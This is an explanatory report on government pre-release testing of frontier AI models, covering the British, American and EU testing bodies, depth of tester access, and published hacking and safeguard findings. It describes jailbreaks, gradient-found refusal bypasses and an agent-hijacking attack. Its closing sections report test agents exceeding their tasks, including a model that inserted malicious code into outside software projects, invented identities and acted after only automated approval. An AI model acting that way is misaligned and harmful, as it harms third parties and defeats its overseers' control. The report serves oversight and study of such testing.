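# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, and the case for staged and tiered access

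## Frontier models, safety tests and the bodies that run them

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines an AI model before the developer releases it to customers or the public. Since 2023 the British and American governments have set up offices to test the most capable models, and the European Union has set up a regulator with legal powers over the companies that make them. Developers have also grown warier of releasing a new model to everyone at once. Some choose staged release, in which the same model goes to larger groups over time, with a decision at each step. Tiered access gives different users different capabilities or safeguards at the same time, depending on who they are and what they need. For example, a hospital's security team might get help with attack code that an anonymous subscriber would be refused.

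Most of this report concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is unremarkable by late 2026. The models' generality matters as much as their capability. The same model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about microbiology, so a developer can't tell from its purpose what people will be able to do with it, and someone has to test it to find out.

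### From training to release

A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that start out more or less random. Over weeks or months, a program adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text and other data well. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. The developer saves copies throughout training, and the copy an outside tester receives may differ from the one later released to customers.

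A developer's employees usually have a model before anyone else. They use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Public release comes late, and some models are never released. The American testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The announcement's wording covers tests both before and after release, so readers can't tell from the total how many models the government tested before release.

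Developers release models in two main ways. With a hosted service, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. With published weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and retrain it, including to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model this way on 16 June 2026 and that the American centre assessed it. A developer has several ways to act on a worrying test result after launching a hosted model, but a test of a model with published weights is useful mainly if the result arrives before release.

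### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers push it to do its best, especially in dangerous fields such as hacking or weapons. For hacking, testers might build an imitation of a company's computer network, with real software and real flaws. They give the model a command line on one machine and a goal, such as copying a file from a protected server, and record how many of the steps toward that goal it completes. They repeat the test because the same model can fail on one run and succeed on the next.

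Unlike ordinary product testing, these tests try to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so testers give it good tools and plenty of time, and rewrite their instructions when the first version works badly. If the model refuses to attack the network, they learn about its refusal training but not its skill, so developers often give government testers a version with the refusals reduced or removed. Even then, a successful break-in proves that the model can do it, while a failure shows only that these testers did not succeed with the tools and time they had.

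A safeguard is a measure that keeps users from getting harmful help from a model. If a user asks how to make a virus spread more easily between people, the model may decline because its developer trained it to. If it starts to answer, a classifier (a smaller AI system that scans requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous) may cut the answer off. If the user keeps rephrasing the question, the developer's account monitoring may detect the pattern, and staff can close the account.

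A safeguard evaluation tests how hard it is to get past such measures. In the virus case, testers play the malicious user and look for a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is narrow if it extracts one forbidden laboratory step but fails on every other. A universal jailbreak unlocks the whole class of forbidden biology questions, which is far worse because its finder can pass it on to people who couldn't find one themselves. The useful result is how much effort the testers needed to break the safeguards, measured by their hours and level of skill. If they don't succeed, they know that breaking the safeguards takes more work than they put in, but not how much more.

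Capability and safeguard evaluations need to be read together. A model that gives no more help with virology than a library book has little need for a good classifier. Once capability evaluations show that a model could guide a novice through dangerous work, the case for a public release rests almost entirely on the safeguards, and a jailbreak that would only have been embarrassing a year earlier becomes a serious finding. Safeguard evaluations lose most of their value when a model's weights are published, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

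### The testing bodies and their names

Britain moved first, creating a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That autumn the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". In early November he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers and a group of governments agreed, without legal force, that governments should help test new models before and after release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute the same week, and the United States announced its own institute.

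Progress was slow at first, and five months later many developers still had not shared their most advanced models before launch. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said many companies were waiting for the two institutes to agree on common rules and procedures.

In February 2025 ministers renamed the British body the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeping its initials. They said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took it as a sign that the institute would not work on algorithmic bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science and technology department that had housed the institute. Responsibility for it passed to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The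 move puts the institute much closer to the prime minister.

The US AI Safety Institute originated in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, not an act of Congress. It was part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The headline of the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* put "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" before the new name, but those words were never part of it. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he said that the centre would hold AI to national security standards but that those standards would not limit innovators.

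At the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered every executive agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its writing. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October, so the change came within about two weeks of the order. The order did not change what the centre tests. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reports that it defines Super Intelligence as whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. CAISI and CAISSI are the same office, and CAISI remains the more practical name because most documents from 2025 and 2026 use it.

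The first renaming came with a change of emphasis, and people expected the centre to turn from safety towards speeding AI up. But it kept testing, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* points to its published evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST says the centre's current remit covers voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations that concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also looks for hidden backdoors in the systems of foreign adversaries. It is also supposed to represent the United States abroad against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. That is an unusual job for a testing laboratory, and it means the centre is not neutral between American and foreign models, however good its measurements are.

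It is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. By November 2026 it had no permanent director, and its staff had begun to report informally to the White House, which has raised doubts about its independence.

The EU AI Office was set up in 2024 as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its authority comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and extends to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and call for corrective measures, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The British and American bodies have no comparable powers and rely on developers to give them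 access voluntarily, but they have a longer record of examining models before launch.

Other governments, including those of Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia, later set up their own bodies, and several of these bodies have worked together in an international network since 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title as the UK and US had done with their institutes earlier that year.

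### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

The US institute had existed for most of a year before it signed a formal agreement with any developer. *US AI Safety Institute*, a page on the reference wiki EA Crux Project, dates the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. The US institute's first joint evaluation with the British institute examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

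Both relationships continued after the change of president and the centre's change of name, but their purpose shifted from safety in general towards security. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre the task of working with leading American developers to protect the private sector from security risks, including malicious hackers, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

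On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. The new agreements cover evaluation before a model is public, further assessment afterwards and joint research. The centre had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that those two partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend and usually bind neither. NIST did not mention Meta or Amazon.

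The timing did not look accidental. A day earlier, reports had appeared that the administration was considering clearance of new models before release, a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized speed. The executive order that followed on 2 June, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026), stopped well short of that. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

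### Examination, consequence and access

People who argue about government testing often argue about different things. In practice, the developer always examines a model first. One dispute is over whether an outside body should examine it too, whether that body should belong to a government, and how much of the model it may see and change. The American agreements cover little beyond these questions. A supporter of outside testing has to believe that outsiders will find problems that the developer missed or had reasons not to look for.

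A bad test result might go to the developer as advice, delay the launch until engineers fix the problem, or lead a regulator to forbid release altogether. Many developers commit in advance to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that triggers stronger protections or limits on release. Others ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools and models. Either way, people who would restrict release because of a test result must believe that performance in a laboratory predicts harm outside it well enough to justify holding back a useful product. Wanting a model tested doesn't require that belief, so someone can favour compulsory testing and still oppose a government veto.

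The developer must also decide who may use the model after testing. Between releasing it to everyone and releasing it to no one, the developer can start with trusted partners, which are organisations vetted for early access or for a version with fewer safeguards. It can then widen access later or keep it limited. The case for such limits depends on somebody being able to tell the right users from the wrong ones, and on the right ones doing something worthwhile with their head start. No evaluation of the model can establish either point, because both are about people.

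## What access a government tester needs

A developer that agrees to outside testing still has to decide what access to give the tester. The tester might get an ordinary customer account, a version of the model that no longer refuses any request, or permission to inspect all of the model's internals at the developer's offices. This depth of access, meaning how much of a model a tester may see and change, largely determines how useful the results are. Testers also need time, documents and computing power, and they may have plenty of one and almost none of another.

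### What the tester can query

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a nerve agent. Its testers open a customer account and put 200 questions to the finished product, which declines 195 of them. This score doesn't establish that the model is safe, because developers could train a model with no grasp of the chemistry and a model with a specialist's knowledge to refuse equally often. The difference would become apparent only when somebody found a jailbreak, and by then the model with the specialist's knowledge might have millions of users.

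Testers need what developers call a helpful-only version, which is the same model without the training that makes it refuse. They also need the developer to switch off the classifiers. On a set of 200 questions, a model with little knowledge of the subject might then get 20 right and one with expert knowledge 170, so the scores measure capability. Testers still need the finished product to evaluate its safeguards.

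Testers who can't get a helpful-only version can try to jailbreak the product themselves, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists this among its methods. It's a poor substitute because finding a jailbreak may take days, and if the answers are muddled, testers can't tell whether the model or the jailbreak is the cause.

Even a helpful-only model may give a vague reply about the nerve agent. Testers can interpret such a reply better if they can read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which customers often can't see in full. If the reasoning contains a correct synthesis that the model left out of its reply, the testers know that the reply understates its ability. Without the reasoning, they would record a failure. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues,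 2026) gives this as a main reason to share the reasoning.

All of this is still black-box access, in which testers put text in and read what comes out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that such access can't support a rigorous audit, however many questions the testers ask. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a clean result never rules out a fault. Every test set could miss a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that makes the model misbehave. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

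Grey-box access adds some internal readings. Log-probabilities, which show the probability a model assigns to each possible next word, are among the most useful. If a model gets a multiple-choice question right 30% of the time, testers who ask it 100 times can estimate that rate only to within about nine percentage points either way, whereas log-probabilities can show it after a single query. They offer no such shortcut for a six-hour hacking task, because the outcome depends on thousands of choices and on how the target network responds.

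With white-box access, testers see everything, including the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. A program can use the gradients to find inputs that get past the model's refusals. These inputs often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. Activations can also help show that something is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If the activations contain no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against pandering than any number of even-handed answers.

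Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading activations are imperfect. The evidence for white-box testing is also incomplete because it comes mostly from models with published weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the necessary minimum. Testers can run the same test on models of any design, and they observe the system's actual behaviour with less risk of leaking its secrets. These are strong arguments for questions about the product itself, such as whether a hiring tool marks down women. They are weaker for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker will try to remove the safeguards that shape the product's behaviour. The paper also leaves open when testers need more than black-box access, so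 the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

### What the tester can change

A model in a bare chat window can do less than the same model with a web browser, a file system and a program that prompts it to try again after each failure. The AI Security Institute builds these kinds of tools for its tests and adjusts settings such as the randomness of the model's word choice. Even so, it said after its first year that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

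Fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small set of examples, can reveal knowledge that tests of the helpful-only model miss. In the nerve-agent case, the helpful-only model might still fail because the developer had trained it to give wrong answers on that subject. If brief fine-tuning brings the right answers back, the model already had the knowledge. Casper and colleagues point to experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If the model still fails after fine-tuning, the testers have better grounds for thinking that it lacks the knowledge.

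The importance of a test result from a fine-tuned model depends on who else could reproduce it. Anyone can fine-tune a model with published weights, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. If a developer hosts a model without offering fine-tuning, no customer could reproduce the result unless someone stole the weights.

Testers can also make a model look more capable than it is by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring. The British institute therefore keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

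### Documents, staff, computing power and time

Documents mostly help testers decide what to test. If a developer says that it filtered chemistry papers out of the training data, testers can check whether the filter worked. The system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation, may explain why the model refused a question it seemed unable to answer. The developer's test results show what it has already tested. The developer's working fine-tuning code saves testers time, since a good set-up can take weeks or months to get right.

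Outsiders have had little of this access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what third-party assessors had received by then, as far as its authors knew: testing through a programming interface, some unpublished documents, models' written reasoning, helpful-only versions of models, companies' private assurances on particular claims, and one staff interview. For instance, OpenAI assured METR, an American evaluation organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance has some value, but METR had no way to check it.

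Computing power gets less attention, though a shortage of it can ruin a test. Testing a model on 30 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, takes 300 runs. If each run takes six hours and the developer's limits allow 20 at once, the full set takes 90 hours, or almost four days. A tester with a week of access can finish the set only once, which leaves no time to repeat it after improving the tools. The AI Security Institute has released optstop, an open-source tool meant to help evaluators use computing power where it is most useful.

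The British institute has described how long its tests take. It sorts them into tiers and moves to a slower one when a quicker one turns up something worrying:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The institute says that their accuracy is low.
- Standard tests add manual work, such as new attack strategies and some expert probing, and take one to two weeks.
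- The deepest tests can include full expert attacks and trials of how much the model helps human volunteers. They can take several weeks.

Developers have often allowed less time than that. According to Charnock and colleagues, the British institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is enough for the automated tests, but if those find a possible danger, too little time remains before launch for the deeper tests that would confirm it or rule it out.

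The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outsiders longer than that. A longer window can delay a launch, and the developer may keep changing the model during testing, so that the testers report on a version it never releases.

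Scheduling a tester's access by counting back from the launch date may also be the wrong approach. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. A tester who gets access four weeks before public release may start months after the developer's own staff began using the model.

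### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary for describing access, partly because the EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They propose three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to helpful-only and mid-training versions; written reasoning; classifiers on or off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, the company's statements about its own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
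| AL2 | Adds unrestricted fine-tuning, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and direct inspection of classifiers | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps and for cases where the release decision depends on the result. They consider AL2 already "clearly within reach" for developers.

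By these levels, outside testers appeared to have little access in January 2026. The one-week windows fell short even of AL1, and no developer appeared to have told outsiders more about its training data than AL1 requires. Access was better for safeguard testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government testers several versions of their classifiers, along with design details, known weaknesses and the scores that the classifiers assigned. But a government that wants its test to decide whether a model goes on sale would, by this standard, need AL3, which nobody outside the companies was known to have had.

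Charnock and colleagues worked from public documents, and governments may have had deeper access in private. The access levels also don't cover computing power or a classified workspace. A classified workspace matters little to a private evaluator, but a government tester needs one.

### What the American and British testers get

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because these require "very sensitive knowledge". To find out whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to know which steps defeat real weapons makers, write questions about them and recognise a correct answer. The list of questions would itself be useful to a terrorist, so testers can't simply send it to a developer's servers, where it would be stored in the logs.

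The American agreements cover part of this. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. NIST didn't explain in its announcement how a model gets into such an environment. This matters because, if a copy of the weights has to go there, the government acquires something the developer guards more closely than almost anything else it owns.

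Evaluators from other agencies may take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the American centre chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members in November 2024: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. The arrangement is sensible for such a small centre because it can borrow nuclear and biological expertise it could not afford to hire.

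*US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that the administration had not disclosed the details of the agreements. NIST's announcement gives no minimum number of days and doesn't mention fine-tuning, internal readings or training data. "Frequently" also means that some models may have arrived with their safeguards on, and a reassuring result from one of those would mean little.

The executive order of June 2026 has not made things clearer. Its request for early access covers only models that meet a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The NSA's director sets that benchmark and decides which models meet it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. The White House finalised its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework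 was still unpublished.

British testers have the more basic worry that they may not get new models before release at all. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that developers could again share models early without running afoul of the administration. The institute is used to having a week or two to test a model, so a 17-day gap could cover an entire pre-release test. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee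 access to new models before release.

### Theft, trade secrets and dangerous results

Developers have good reasons to limit testers' access. Anyone who steals the weights can keep using the model indefinitely, without its safeguards. Even leaked log-probabilities can be enough to work out parts of a model's design. Evaluators who test for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and the American centre now has agreements with five competing developers.

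*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, leaving evaluators without what they need to do their work. The dangers it lists include stolen passwords and access that nobody remembers to shut off, which are probably more likely than a spy copying the weights. Google supported the work. The paper covers only private evaluators, so its advice applies to governments by analogy.

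The main technical solution is to let testers work on the model without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which testers run their own analyses, including white-box ones, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Testers could also develop their methods on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Neither approach is foolproof, because some internal readings would let a determined tester reconstruct the weights. Each request therefore needs checking, and in 2024 building an interface both secure and flexible enough was still a research problem. A simpler option is to bring testers to the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants. That would protect the developer's secrets, but a government would hesitate to take classified questions there.

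Contracts cover some of the remaining risks. Developers can require confidentiality agreements, prohibit conflicts of interest, give evaluators accounts that expire, limit each person's access to what the task requires, and log everything they do. Financial auditors have worked under similar rules for decades. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than outside evaluators, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

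A helpful-only model is useful for more than testing, and no contract removes that problem. The NSA's work includes breaking into foreign networks, so a developer that gives it a skilled hacking model without refusals has to trust the agency to use it only for testing.

The test results also need protection. A transcript in which a model correctly explains a nerve agent is hazardous, and so is a description of a working jailbreak. Testers can cut the dangerous passages or restrict the full report to a few readers with strong security. But Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. Testers can usually publish both without revealing dangerous details. For example, the public can better judge how much to trust a clean result if it knows that testers had a helpful-only version for six days and did no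 fine-tuning.

The test environment also has to contain the model. In August 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test. It had given them internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they went beyond their task. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. The institute was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, though the new controls may make the tests less like a real attack.

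## What government tests have found

British and American testers have examined dozens of models but have published few of the results individually. The public record consists mostly of the AI Security Institute's reports on hacking and developers' own accounts. Some tests found flaws, which the developers then fixed. Others produced measurements relevant to how developers rate the danger of their models, and a few findings had no publicly visible effect.

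The two governments' institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024, and then OpenAI's o1. They compared each with earlier models on biology, hacking and software development. Publicly known jailbreaks got past most of Claude's safeguards. Both reports came out after the models launched, and neither recommended for or against release. In 2025 the testers began working more closely with the developers' engineers, which makes it easier to link their findings to particular changes.

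### Flaws that developers fixed

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and draw on a user's other accounts (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, the American centre, used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product and found two previously unknown flaws. Under some conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers that the agent could reach in that session and posed as the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

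The CAISI team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking an AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

This is one of the most concrete American results on record. It supports a premise of outside testing, because people with a different mix of skills found something the developer had missed. But customers already had the product, so the test didn't protect the public before launch. And OpenAI could make the repair quickly only because it hosts the model.

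The British institute began work on the same product earlier, in May 2025, when it started looking for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, the internal rules on biological misuse and unreleased prototypes of the safeguards. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations, and OpenAI turned off the system that would have banned their accounts.

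The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again, with meetings roughly every week. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's code, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. It also closed gaps in the product's configuration that had let harmful material in or out unchecked.

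The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts, so an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finding one. Some of the flaws the testers found would have been much harder for a real attacker to discover, because the testers had help that no attacker would get.

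This test comes closer than any other published test to showing that a government found flaws and a developer fixed them before release. OpenAI released GPT-5 after about three months of this work. But it didn't date the individual fixes, so outsiders can't tell how many it made before either launch.

Anthropic published a similar account the same month. British and American testers had examined several versions of the classifiers that block requests to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for help with biological weapons. They found ways to disguise such requests, and one universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability. NIST later credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" at both companies. All the parties had reason to describe the collaboration favourably, but the changes are specific enough to be believable.

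Flaws in safeguards are probably the easiest findings for a developer to act on. A repair may take days or weeks of engineering, and the developer can often keep its launch date. The developer has no comparable fix when a test shows that the model itself is skilled at hacking.

### Measurements of hacking ability

The British institute's most detailed published results on model capabilities are about hacking, which it tests in two main ways. Capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time by having the model break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, or imitation network, the model must chain many steps together.

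Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing power, so the score probably understates what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

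The same model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system. The AI Security Institute warned against reading much into this because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, before its skill with industrial equipment could be tested. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer copy of the model, still called Mythos Preview, later solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that had used the first result to reassure people about power stations would soon have had to retract that reassurance.

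The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones. The institute attributes such gains largely to general improvements in programming and autonomy, not to deliberate training in hacking. If so, developers can't easily prevent these gains by leaving hacking out of training.

The institute's estimate of the trend also changed quickly. The institute measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew a little under threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models surpassed the earlier projections.

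The Last Ones was a weakly defended network. To create a harder test, the institute built a series of new ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls. Its designers had analysed the likely threats to the network and reviewed its security design, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). They didn't plant a route for an attacker to find, so a model had to discover a way in that they had not intended.

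The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models solved Zero Energy without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
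|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first copy tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer copy | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first copy tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer copy | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

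Small differences in this table mean little. With ten attempts each, two equally capable models could score 3 and 6. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is hard to get by luck, because a model that succeeds 75% of the time would do it in only about 3% of such tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost was $168. The speed of progress surprised even the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Eight months earlier, completing the much easier range had been news.

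Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack on a company through the public product:

- The institute disabled the hacking safeguards that ordinary customers face.
- Nobody was defending the network. A real company might have noticed the intruder and cut it off partway through.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers had intended.

The setup error is the most awkward of these because it wasn't part of the design. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the comparison between the models is still valid, and the gap is large. But the results can't show how often either Astra model would have broken in from the intended starting point. They also don't directly show how the models would perform against a network with an alert security team, which the institute said in April that future ranges should include.

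It is hard to establish whether these measurements informed anyone's rating. In September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the top level on its own risk scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, supports the rating with the company's own tests and mentions no government results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, adds tests by Irregular, a private security company.

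The card also mentions a monitoring method that the British institute "intends to use during cyber evaluations", which suggests that the institute still had much of its hacking work on Astra to do. When Zero Energy's results appeared three months later, the institute said they supported OpenAI's rating. That is useful confirmation from a body with no stake in selling the model, but it came after the decision.

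The order of events was similar for Mythos Preview. The institute's report refers back to Anthropic's announcement and doesn't connect its results to the company's decision to limit access. The institute may have shared results privately before then, but nothing it published shows that it did.

### Findings with no visible effect

The system card for GPT-6 Astra contains the most troubling government finding published so far. The British institute tested whether the model would stay within the limits of a task when it was struggling. It simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models stood in for the outside world, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

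In some runs Astra went outside the exercise and attacked unrelated open-source software projects. It tried to insert malicious code into them and invented identities to win their developers' trust. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because the harm spreads to everyone who uses the software.

Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Clear instructions therefore help a great deal, but even at the lower rate, an agent running thousands of tasks a day would break the rule several times a day.

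The institute later published a higher figure, 29.2% of simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). The two figures must come from different runs or different ways of counting, and neither is a good estimate of how often Astra would run such attacks in ordinary use.

The model's written reasoning makes it less likely that the result was a misunderstanding. In a subset of runs especially likely to produce the behaviour, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and often broke them anyway. It usually tried to ask the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies, even when it recognised them as automated.

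A serious objection to the test is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the set-up. If it attacks outside targets only when it knows they are fake, the test reveals little about its behaviour in the real world. The institute replies that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before causing real incidents. It was still running experiments on this question when the card appeared.

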